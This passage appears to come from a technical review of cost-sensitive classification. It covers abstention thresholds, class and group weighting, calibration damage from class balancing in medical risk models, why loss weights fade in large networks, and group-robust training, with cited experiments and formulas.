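When a model is too simple to get all its probabilities right, cross-entropy uses some of its limited capacity on differences between scores that don't affect any decision. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that if abstaining costs 0.2, a classifier only needs to determine whether a score is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. They trained one cost-sensitive classifier per label to make only that distinction, without estimating probabilities.

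*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches mathematically. Training directly on the costs does better when no choice of parameters brings the model close enough to the truth, while estimating probabilities first can do better when the model is nearly right. The theorems cover decisions on a continuous scale, such as how much stock a shop should order, so they only suggest what might hold for labels. A large modern network can fit almost any pattern, so scarce data is more likely to be a problem for it than limited capacity.

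When a classifier is trained on few examples of a class, its scores for that class are too noisy to reliably distinguish small differences, for example between 0.3% and 1%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class works better. Google made this kind of fix when it set a higher threshold for "gun".

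If a system outputs only a label, there are no scores to multiply the costs by. This matters more now that people use chatbots to identify what is in a picture. A user can state the costs in the request, but the model may not act on them. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a study of memory in models that accept both pictures and text, reports results for the same questions under two scoring schemes.

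In the first scheme, a right answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 1, so answering had a positive expected score at any confidence above 25%. In the second, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4, so the threshold rose to 80%. No model abstained meaningfully more often under the harsher scheme, and many abstained less. Most gained a little from knowing the right scheme, but many still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. Using the model's internal probabilities instead may not solve this, because *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) warns that they can remain poorly calibrated after the later stages of a language model's training.

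### Putting numbers on the costs

Hartnett and colleagues avoided stating 999,000 separate costs by splitting the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 900 ordinary ones and 100 sensitive ones. They then needed only four costs: 1 for a confusion among ordinary labels, 2 for one among sensitive labels, 5 for a false alarm and 200 for missing something sensitive. Even four costs can be hard to justify, and they chose theirs mostly arbitrarily.

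Even a two-by-two cost matrix can be filled in incorrectly. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. Elkan objects that refusing a loan leaves the bank's assets unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal must have the same entry. The profit of 1 should be recorded under loans that customers repay.

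The slip changes no individual decision, because both versions imply that the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six. It does distort the totals. Four repaid loans leave the bank 8 units better off than one customer of each of the four kinds, but the published matrix gives a difference of 6. The scikit-learn tutorial *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* still uses the 5-to-1 costs.

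More seriously, neither version counts the applicant's loss. If a wrongful refusal costs the applicant 2 on top of the bank's 1, the threshold rises from one in six to three in eight. The bank should then approve many people it would otherwise have refused, but it has no commercial reason to use the higher threshold.

People also disagree about how bad an error is, and the way a designer combines their answers can determine whether the classifier applies a label. Suppose ten people rate the harm of labelling a person "gorilla", and nine say 1 while the tenth says 1,000. Using the average, about 101, would nearly eliminate the label from photos of people, while using the median, 1, would leave it on the concert photo. The tenth person may be the only one who has been the target of the insult, but decision theory doesn't determine whether that person's answer should count for more.

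The harm done by the label "gorilla" also depends on who is in the photo, because of a history of racist comparisons between Black people and apes that the labelled images don't contain. A labeller that applied a higher penalty only for Black people would first have to guess each person's race, which would add another source of errors and another reason for offence. It is simpler to apply the high penalty for everyone, although this leaves a few more gorillas unlabelled.

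### Leaving the costs uncertain

Russell would have the labeller treat the missing numbers as uncertain and ask its designers about them. Turney notes that a probability distribution can represent such uncertainty. Suppose the designers think there is a 90% chance that labelling a person "gorilla" costs 1 and a 10% chance that it costs 1,000. The average cost is again about 101. The expected-cost rule only multiplies costs by probabilities, so the labeller would act as if it knew the cost was 101.

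Uncertainty therefore affects a single label only through the average, but it also makes questions worth asking. Suppose a photo is scored gorilla 0.95 and person 0.05. Without asking, the expected cost of displaying "gorilla" is about 5, so the labeller abstains at a cost of 0.3. If it asks first, there is a 90% chance that it can safely display "gorilla", at an expected cost of 0.05, and a 10% chance that it will abstain. The average cost is then 0.075. The saving is small for one photo, but one answer covers every similar photo the labeller will ever see, so even a question with a high cost would be worth asking.

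The proposal still depends on someone considering that the cost might be 1,000. If the designers gave that cost no probability, the labeller would not ask about it. The designers must also know the answer, and a team that has never heard the insult might answer 1. Asking is still better than silently using a default, because it makes somebody responsible for the number before release. Russell worries more broadly that correcting objectives by trial and error, which was possible for a photo app, will become too dangerous as machines become more capable.

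### Who gets no label

Abstention can help some groups much more than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard models on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text, and let them abstain when their confidence was low. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose on every dataset. But when the task was to recognise hair colour in celebrity photos, accuracy for the worst-off group fell as the models abstained more.

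In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. The gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

This happened because the models were often confident and wrong about the group with the lowest accuracy. For example, doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, and those are the patients who may still need a diagnosis. A confidence threshold removes only the errors made with low confidence. When Jones and colleagues first trained models to be about equally accurate for all groups, abstention improved accuracy for every group.

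Later work mostly confirms the risk but does not show that it is universal. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict pupils' answers and abstain on about 20% of them. The abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender, but it rose with age, from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones. This measure differs from the one Jones and colleagues used, because two groups can have the same abstention rate and very different error rates on the remaining cases.

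Forcing a classifier to answer every time doesn't guarantee fairness either. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof that some fairness criteria, including equal error rates across groups, can't always be met unless the classifier may abstain. Some newer methods therefore balance abstentions across groups, though usually only broad ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse not to serve people it would rather avoid.

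How much an abstention harms someone depends on what happens next. Sargeant and colleagues argue that in lending, it sends some applicants to a slower manual review. If those applicants come disproportionately from one ethnic group, the lender risks unlawful discrimination under UK law, even if the threshold is formally the same for everyone. They consider it legally safer to show the loan officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, but concede that nobody yet knows whether this leads to better decisions. A photo app can't use this approach, because labelling a person "gorilla" is insulting even with a warning beside the label.

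## Experiments on class weights

Engineers can account for how harmful each type of error is during training, rather than afterward, by giving one class a larger weight in the loss. In a small statistical model, the weight has the intended effect, although the scores are no longer accurate probabilities. In a large neural network, the effect can almost disappear as training continues.

### What a weight does to the scores

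Suppose a program estimates the risk of cancer from a scan, and its designers consider a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. They give the cancer class a weight of w = 9. Take all the patients whose scans look alike to the program, and let p be the share of them who have cancer. If the program gives each of them a score of q, their average loss is

$$-w\,p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

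Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which rearranges to

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=w\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The weight therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by w. With w = 9, the scores come out like this:

| True risk | Weighted score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |

A cut-off of 0.5 on the weighted score flags a patient when wp is greater than 1 − p. This happens when the true risk is above 1/(1 + w), which is 10% for w = 9. The expected-cost rule gives the same threshold when a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive. With enough data and a flexible enough model, weighting the loss and moving the threshold therefore select the same patients for biopsy.

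Training with a weight of 9 raises the scores above the true risks. A patient with a weighted score of 50% has a 10% risk, so a doctor who reads out the score as a probability will frighten people for no reason. A clinic could also count the greater harm of a missed case twice, by training with a weight of 9 and then applying a threshold of 10% to the weighted scores. It would then order a biopsy for anyone whose true risk is above 1 in 82. Dividing the odds by the weight corrects the scores, but the user of a finished product may not know that a weight was used.

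Engineers often choose weights to compensate for unequal class sizes, without considering how much harm each kind of error does. If 1% of patients have a disease, this method gives the disease a weight of 99 and lowers the effective threshold to 1%. A missed case is then treated as 99 times as bad as a false alarm only because the disease is rare, so a harmless rash would get the same weight as an equally rare cancer.

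### Inflated risks in medicine

Medical researchers have measured this distortion most carefully, because doctors use the scores themselves and not just the labels. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) ran the basic experiment in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. Instead of changing the weights, they balanced the classes in the training set by discarding healthy patients, copying sick ones or generating artificial sick ones. But including every sick patient nine times gives the same loss as a weight of 9, so the odds formula predicts what should happen.

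The main measure was the calibration intercept, the number to add to a model's log-odds to make them right on average. It is 0 when the predicted risks are accurate and negative when they are too high. In simulations with logistic regression, the intercepts for balanced training sets were close to the prediction.

| Share of patients with the disease | Intercept predicted by the odds formula | Median intercepts measured |
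|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |

Without balancing, the median intercepts lay between −0.05 and 0.03. An intercept of −4.5 means that the model overstates the odds about 90 times.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also trained models on real data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. Balancing didn't help the models rank malignant tumours above benign ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, the unbalanced models caught only about 30% of the cancers, while the balanced ones caught between 69% and 75%. Lowering the unbalanced models' cut-off to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training set, had about the same effect, and the predicted risks stayed accurate.

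The inflated risks would have led doctors to refer too many women. According to the odds formula, a doctor who meant to refer women with a risk above 30% would have referred those with a true risk above about 9%. At thresholds of 30% or higher, the balanced models did more harm than good by the researchers' measure, so referring nobody would have been better.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) extend the finding to other models in *Tipping the Balance*. They retrained eight types of model on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. The models' scores for ranking patients changed by 0.01 or less after balancing, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the predicted risks became clearly worse for most models. In one dataset, where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, copying the cases moved one model's intercept from −0.20 to −3.27. The odds formula predicts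 a shift of −3.2.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested class weights directly. Models trained with balancing weights predicted risks that were off by 23 to 29 percentage points on average. Refitting two of the models without the weights cut the error to 0.3 points or less.

Researchers disagree about how easily the damage can be repaired. In the cardiovascular study, a standard correction applied after training reduced every model's error to half a percentage point or less. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which standard corrections did not fully remove the error. The results may differ because the classes were balanced in different ways. A class weight changes the odds by a known factor, while adding artificial patients can also cause a model to learn false patterns,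 such as impossible combinations of laboratory values.

A few of Andersen and colleagues' results don't fit the odds formula. In a model of deaths in intensive care, where the formula predicts an intercept of about −3.0, discarding survivors produced −3.16 but copying the patients who died produced only −0.91. A likely reason is that the model was flexible enough to fit those patients almost perfectly without the copies, so adding them changed little. Large neural networks are much more flexible in this way.

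### Why the effect fades in a large network

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image networks on 5,000 photos of cats and 5,000 of dogs. They used 17 different weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and ran each from nine random starting points. Each network went through the photos 1,000 times, far more than it needed to label all of them correctly. They counted how many test photos each network labelled "dog".

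Early in training, this share depended strongly on the weights, but by the end it had no clear relation to them. The networks mostly agreed even about individual photos. On a typical test photo, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is slightly inflated relative to the second because it uses a majority vote over nine networks for each weighting. A 65,536-fold change in the relative weights seems to have affected the final labels no more than a change in the random starting point did.

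To see why, we can picture the training photos as dots on a sheet of paper, with the cats on the left, the dogs on the right and an empty strip between them. The classifier draws a line down the strip and labels everything to its left "cat". Every dot is on the correct side, so there are no errors for a class weight to multiply. If only errors count in training, the weight therefore doesn't favor one line in the strip over another.

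Cross-entropy does count a little more than errors, because even a correctly labelled dot has a small loss until its score reaches 1. Suppose the nearest cat is 1 unit to the left of the middle of the strip and the nearest dog is 1 unit to the right. The loss on a correctly labelled dot at distance d from the line is roughly e^(−sd), where s is the steepness with which the scores change from "cat" to "dog". If cats have weight w and the line is x units to the right of the middle, the loss on the two nearest dots is about

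$$w\,e^{-s(1+x)}+e^{-s(1-x)}$$

The loss is lowest at x = log(w)/(2s), where w is the weight and s is the steepness. With a weight of 256 and a steepness of 10, the line moves 0.28 units towards the dogs, which gives the cats more room. With a steepness of 100, it moves only 0.03 units. Once every dot is on the correct side, training can always lower the loss further by making the scores steeper, so the steepness keeps growing and the line moves back towards the middle.

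Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved this for straight boundaries in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. If a line can separate the classes, the weights affect how fast training approaches the final line but not where that line ends up. If the classes overlap, the weights also move the boundary. The effect was so regular in medicine because a logistic regression with a handful of predictors can't separate thousands of sick and healthy patients, so some errors always remain and the weights change where the boundary falls.

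The fading matters even though a clear photo of a dog shows a dog whatever the weights are. The networks in the original experiment mislabelled 15–20% of the test photos, and a designer sets a weight to influence which kinds of error they make. To test whether the weights would matter if clear photos were sometimes labelled wrongly, Byrd and Lipton repeated the experiment after giving 5% of the training photos the wrong label. The odds that a clear photo of a dog was labelled "cat" were then 1 to 19, so any weight above 19 on cats should have made "cat" the better answer for every photo. But the network memorised the wrong labels too, and the weights still made little difference.

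The effect of class weights fades slowly, and engineers often stop training before it is gone. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise when two sentences have the same meaning. Engineers usually make three or four passes through the examples for such a task, but the most strongly weighted models needed over 100 to settle. A weight may therefore work in a product after a short training run, then stop working when engineers train the next version for longer.

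An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the network's parameters to the loss, restored part of the effect. It stops the steepness from growing without limit, so the line stays off-centre. Dropout, another common safeguard against memorising, randomly switches off parts of the network during training. It doesn't limit the steepness, and it didn't restore the effect. With an L2 penalty, however, what a weight of 9 means depends partly on the penalty's strength. Engineers choose that strength for other reasons, and nobody has a rule for converting it into how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

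*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) reports a small replication in which networks trained with different class weights converged after about 230 passes through the training data. An L2 penalty helped when the training set had as many cats as dogs, but not when one class was much rarer, which is when engineers are most likely to use weights.

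### Replacing the loss function

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the fading to the shape of cross-entropy. Its loss on correctly labelled examples shrinks exponentially, so a small increase in steepness cancels even a very large weight. They replaced this part of the loss with one that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/z, where z is how far the score is on the correct side. In the picture of the dots, the loss becomes

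$$\frac{w}{s(1+x)}+\frac{1}{s(1-x)}$$

The steepness s now divides both terms equally, so it does not affect the best position of the line. With a weight of 256, the line settles 0.88 units towards the dogs and stays there however long training continues.

They tested the new loss on the same kind of network, using ten times as many photos of cats as of dogs for training and equal numbers for testing. With cross-entropy, adding class weights lowered accuracy from 60.5% to 57.8%. With the new loss, the same weights raised accuracy from 56.4% to 60.4%, and larger weights raised it to 63.0%. But weighted cross-entropy reached 62.5% when they stopped training early, so most of the improvement was available without a new loss.

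The larger weights came from a proof by Wang and colleagues that, for an idealised dataset, the new loss works well when the weight is close to the cube of the imbalance. If there are ten cats for every dog, the weight on dogs should be about 1,000. The weight is then a setting that produces balanced errors and is no longer a measure of how bad any error is.

### Adjusting the scores inside the loss

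Other researchers keep cross-entropy and change the scores that go into it. A network first produces a raw score f_c for each class c, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds the logarithm of each class's share of the training set, π_c, to its raw score during training:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{f_y+\tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_c e^{f_c+\tau\log\pi_c}}$$

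Here y is the true class and τ is a setting, normally 1. Suppose 90% of the photos show cats and 10% show dogs. If the raw scores for a photo are equal, the adjustment turns them into 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog". A photo of a dog then has a loss of 2.30 and a photo of a cat 0.11. To reduce the loss on dog photos, the network has to learn to give them higher raw scores for "dog". These higher scores remain when the engineers drop the adjustment after training. The method applies Elkan's correction for class frequencies during training.

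An added constant has the same weakness as a weight, because it too becomes negligible as the raw scores grow. In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues proposed the vector-scaling loss, which can also multiply the raw scores:

$$L=-\omega_y\log\frac{e^{\Delta_y f_y+\iota_y}}{\sum_c e^{\Delta_c f_c+\iota_c}}$$

The weight is ω, the added constant is ι and the multiplier is Δ. Setting every Δ to 1 and every ι to 0 gives weighted cross-entropy. Setting every Δ and ω to 1 and every ι to the logarithm of its class's share gives logit adjustment.

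Kini and colleagues proved that when the boundary is a straight line and the classes are separable, only the multipliers affect where the line ends up. If the multiplier for cats is a third of the one for dogs, the line ends up three times as far from the nearest cat as from the nearest dog. The class that needs protection therefore gets the smaller multiplier. Early in training this has the opposite effect, because a small multiplier at first works like a small weight. The added constants are meant to compensate for this. They also defined a version with separate settings for groups of people.

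Wang and colleagues compared these methods on their cat and dog photos, training every network until it labelled the whole training set correctly.

| Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 60.5% |
| Cross-entropy with class weights | 57.8% |
| Logit adjustment | 66.9% |
| Slowly shrinking loss, tuned | 67.3% |
| Vector-scaling loss, settings from the published range | 58.6% |
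| Vector-scaling loss, wider search | 69.3% |

Logit adjustment did well even though, in theory, its effect should also fade. The theory describes the result of unlimited training, and these networks stopped long before that. The two rows for the vector-scaling loss differ by almost 11 points, which is more than the difference between most of the methods, so a comparison of losses can easily end up measuring how thoroughly each one was tuned.

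### Results since 2025

By 2025 researchers had moved from asking whether weights work in large networks to asking when they work and how large they should be. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) studied last-layer retraining, in which engineers refit only the final layer of a trained network on a small set of new examples. The final layer is often too simple to separate those examples, so some errors remain and the weights still have an effect.

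The usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes, turns out to be too small. Stromberg and colleagues derived the weight that gives both classes the same error rate in an idealised dataset, for a final layer trained with squared error:

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

Here π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the rare and the common class, and δ is the number of features that the final layer uses divided by the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the examples, the usual weight is 4. The formula gives 7 with five examples per feature (δ = 0.2) and approaches 4 as the number of examples per feature grows. As δ approaches 0.4, the weight grows without limit, and beyond that point no weight can make the two error rates equal.

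Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on photos of celebrities with and without straight hair, and on photos of planes and trucks. With 20 retraining examples, of which only one or two showed planes, the formula gives planes a weight of about 21, while the ratio of the class sizes gives 10. The larger weight produced more even error rates, though the results varied a lot between runs because there were so few planes. The formula also requires the number of features that carry useful information, which they could only estimate by a rule of thumb.

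*Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, December 2025) compared nine losses on three image datasets with very uneven class sizes. It measured balanced error, the average of the error rates of the classes, which counts a rare class as much as a common one. Plain class weights did slightly worse than no weights in 11 of 12 comparisons. The training included an L2 penalty, a partial remedy that was evidently not enough.

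Their own two losses did best in all 12. One of them, GLA, generalises logit adjustment. The other, GCA, keeps the class weights but also rescales the raw scores by a different factor for each class. These are the results for ten classes of images in which the largest class had 100 times as many examples as the smallest:

| Training loss | Balanced error |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.2% |
| Cross-entropy with class weights | 28.0% |
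| Logit adjustment | 22.3% |
| GCA | 21.9% |
| GLA | 20.7% |

The test set was as uneven as the training set, so the smallest class had about ten test images, and one more mistake on it would raise the balanced error by a point. The advantage over class weights is too large and consistent to be an accident, but the order of the last three rows is less certain.

Cortes and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, logit adjustment reliably leads to the lowest balanced error only if τ is 1. In the earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues, the best value of τ was 3. As with the weights, the theoretically correct setting can differ greatly from the one that works best on a limited dataset.

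All of these experiments measure success by whether a network does as well on rare classes as on common ones. None tests whether the network weighs errors by a stated ratio, such as counting one missed cancer as much as nine false alarms. Like plain class weights, the new losses can't target one specific confusion, such as labeling a person as a gorilla.

### Checking that a weight had an effect

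The odds formula provides a simple way to check whether a class weight has worked. With a weight of 9, about 10% of the cases with a weighted score near 0.5 should turn out positive. If about half of them do, the weight has had no effect on those decisions. The check requires enough cases with scores near 0.5 that were not used in training. A network that has memorised its training set may produce few such scores, and its designers would then have to train it again without the weight and compare the two networks' errors.

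The effect of moving the threshold does not fade, because the move happens after training. How well it works depends on how accurate the scores are, and a network that has memorised its training set tends to be overconfident.

The fading also makes it harder to assign blame after a harmful error. Designers may declare a missed case 256 times as bad as a false alarm and still release a classifier that makes the same errors as one trained with no weight. An auditor who found a high weight on the relevant class in a company's training code might therefore be wrong to conclude that the designers had allowed for the error and that the data must be at fault, because the code records only what the designers asked for.

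## Experiments on weighting groups of people

Suppose a classifier serves 10,000 people, 9,500 in group A and 500 in group B, and training can arrive at either of two models:

| | Errors on group A | Errors on group B | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1% (95 people) | 60% (300 people) | 3.95% |
| Model 2 | 4% (380 people) | 10% (50 people) | 4.3% |

Training on the average picks model 1 because it makes 35 fewer errors in total, even though it is wrong about most of the people in group B. Model 2 makes 285 more errors on A and 250 fewer on B, so it wins once an error on B counts as more than 1.14 (285/250) errors on A. A weight of 1.2 on group B would be enough. The plain average would also favour model 2 if group B made up 6% of the data.

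Few designers would defend model 1 if they saw this table, but a team that looks only at the average never sees the 60%. The example also favors group weights, because a model exists that does far better on B with little loss elsewhere. In practice, whether such a model exists depends on why the classifier fails on B.

### Misleading features

A classifier may fail on a group simply because the group is small and contributes few terms to the average. It may also fail because a feature that predicts the class for most examples is misleading for that group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this. They combined photos of birds with new backgrounds, so that waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against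 Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the number of training photos of each kind:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

A program that used only the background would label 95% of these photos correctly but get every photo in the two small groups wrong.

Sagawa and colleagues also used two existing datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men, so a network can use a person's apparent sex to help predict hair colour. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nobody", so a network can learn to treat those words as signs of a contradiction.

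Networks trained in the ordinary way looked good on average and did badly on their worst group:

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% |

### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss over everyone with the average loss of whichever group has the highest one:

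$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and ℓ_i is the loss on example i. In the opening example, the highest group error is 60% for model 1 and 10% for model 2. Worst-group training therefore picks model 2, whether group B makes up 5% of the data or 0.5%.

Group DRO is a form of group weighting in which the weights change during training. At each step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant and the loss is that group's loss, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A group with a high loss gains weight until the network improves on it.

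Worst-group training doesn't require anyone to choose weights, but its objective still contains a value judgement. Suppose a third model has error rates of 9% on group A and 9.9% on group B. Worst-group training would select it over model 2, although it makes 475 more errors on A and, on average, only half an error fewer on B. Most designers would probably choose model 2.

### Why worst-group training needed strong regularisation

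With the usual training settings, the new objective made no difference on CelebA and very little on MultiNLI. The networks labelled almost every training example correctly, including the 56 photos of waterbirds on land, so the loss was close to zero in every group and there was almost nothing left to correct. Class weights lose their effect in large networks for the same reason. The networks still got many new photos of waterbirds on land wrong, so they had probably memorised the 56 without learning what a waterbird looks like.

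Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by using a very strong L2 penalty or by stopping training early. The table shows the worst group's accuracy on test photos.

| Training settings | Waterbirds, ordinary loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary loss | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
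| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The penalty was 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. A network penalized that strongly has to get some training photos wrong, and the objective determines which ones. On Waterbirds, the network trained with the ordinary loss correctly labelled only 36% of its worst group's training photos, compared with 97.5% for the one trained with group DRO. The penalty that made group DRO work therefore made ordinary training worse. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help, but early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

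Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy dropped 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is an adjustable constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the smaller group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, the small groups did better still, but the large ones did worse.

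A fixed group weight achieved most of the same improvement on photos. Sagawa and colleagues drew training examples equally often from every group, which has the same aim as weighting each group by the inverse of its size. They then searched for good settings for all three methods and compared worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fixed group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
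| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On MultiNLI, the fixed weights did slightly worse than no weights. They seem to have overemphasised the rarest group, because a group's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn.

Sagawa and colleagues also proved that for simple models, whose loss has a single valley, some fixed weighting gives the same result as worst-group training. Neural networks may have no such weighting. In a two-example case they constructed, the highest loss is 0.6 with worst-group training and 1.0 with any fixed weighting.

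### Groups that nobody has labelled

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Many companies don't record their users' race, and developers can't list every feature that a network might wrongly rely on. Several newer methods therefore use a first network's errors to find the groups. If a network classifies birds mainly by the background, most of the birds it misclassifies will be on unusual backgrounds.

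Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* that if 95% of the photos follow the usual pattern and the network goes by the background 98% of the time, 72% of its errors come from the 5% of photos that break the pattern. Just Train Twice collects the errors of a briefly trained network and gives those examples more weight in a second round of training. Correct-n-Contrast extends this method. EIIL instead searches for a way to divide the training data so that the network's rule works differently in the two parts. Deep feature reweighting is a form of last-layer retraining that uses a small dataset in which every group is equally common.

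Garg and colleagues collected these worst-group accuracies from earlier papers:

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Just Train Twice | validation only | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | validation only | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| EIIL | validation only | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | validation only | 92.1% | 86.9% |

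Engineers set aside validation examples to choose settings, so all of these methods still require somebody to name the groups and label some members. Garg and colleagues' own method needs no group labels. It sends each example that the network gets wrong down a separate branch. In their tests, 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men ended up in such branches, and the method's worst-group accuracy was close to that of the best methods.

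Errors are a weaker sign that a photo breaks the pattern when some training labels are wrong, because the network's predictions will also differ from those labels. If 5% of the labels in the calculation above were wrong, the share of errors from pattern-breaking photos would fall from 72% to about 42%. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) addresses the two problems together, again using group labels only for validation examples.

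One method's results vary more between studies than these methods differ from one another. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.4% in the original paper. *SAGE* (2026) lists it as 89.9%, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* gives 82.2%. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports 65.4% for group DRO applied to the last layer of a network, using a deliberately simple training set-up. A two-point lead for one method over another is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

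The methods also need some examples of the group they are meant to protect. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* removed the 240 pattern-breaking photos from the training set, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82% to 28%. This supports the former Google employees who blamed the "gorilla" label on too few photos of Black people, at least in that no group weight can make up for missing photos. Having some examples may not be enough either. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the small group in the Waterbirds test, and most methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy.

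Octadion and colleagues found that the choice of threshold can matter more than the training method. They studied classifiers that return a set of labels, intended to contain the right one 90% of the time. With one threshold for all groups, the sets from an ordinarily trained network contained the right label for 89% of all Waterbirds photos but only 51% of the photos of waterbirds on land. The worst group's coverage, meaning how often its sets contained the right label, varied by up to 36 percentage points between training methods. With a separate threshold for each group, it varied by at most 2.4 points and averaged between 86% and 88% in every setting they tried.

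With only two classes, however, a set that contains both labels is always right but gives the user no information, so better coverage can just mean more abstention. Group-robust training still tended to help here by producing smaller sets for the worst group. Using separate thresholds also requires knowing or guessing each new case's group, which is harmless when the group is a photo's background but may be harmful when it is a person's race.

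### Reweighting by group and outcome

An older method gives a separate weight to each combination of group and outcome. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call it reweighing, and most later writers call it reweighting. The weight for group s and outcome c is

$$W(s,c)=\frac{P(s)\,P(c)}{P(s,c)}$$

The weight's numerator is how common the combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, and its denominator is how common the combination is in the training data. Kamiran and Calders give an example with ten job applicants, in which the employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants got the job, so if the two were unrelated, 30% of the applicants would be women who got the job. The actual figure is 20%, so each of these women gets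 a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.

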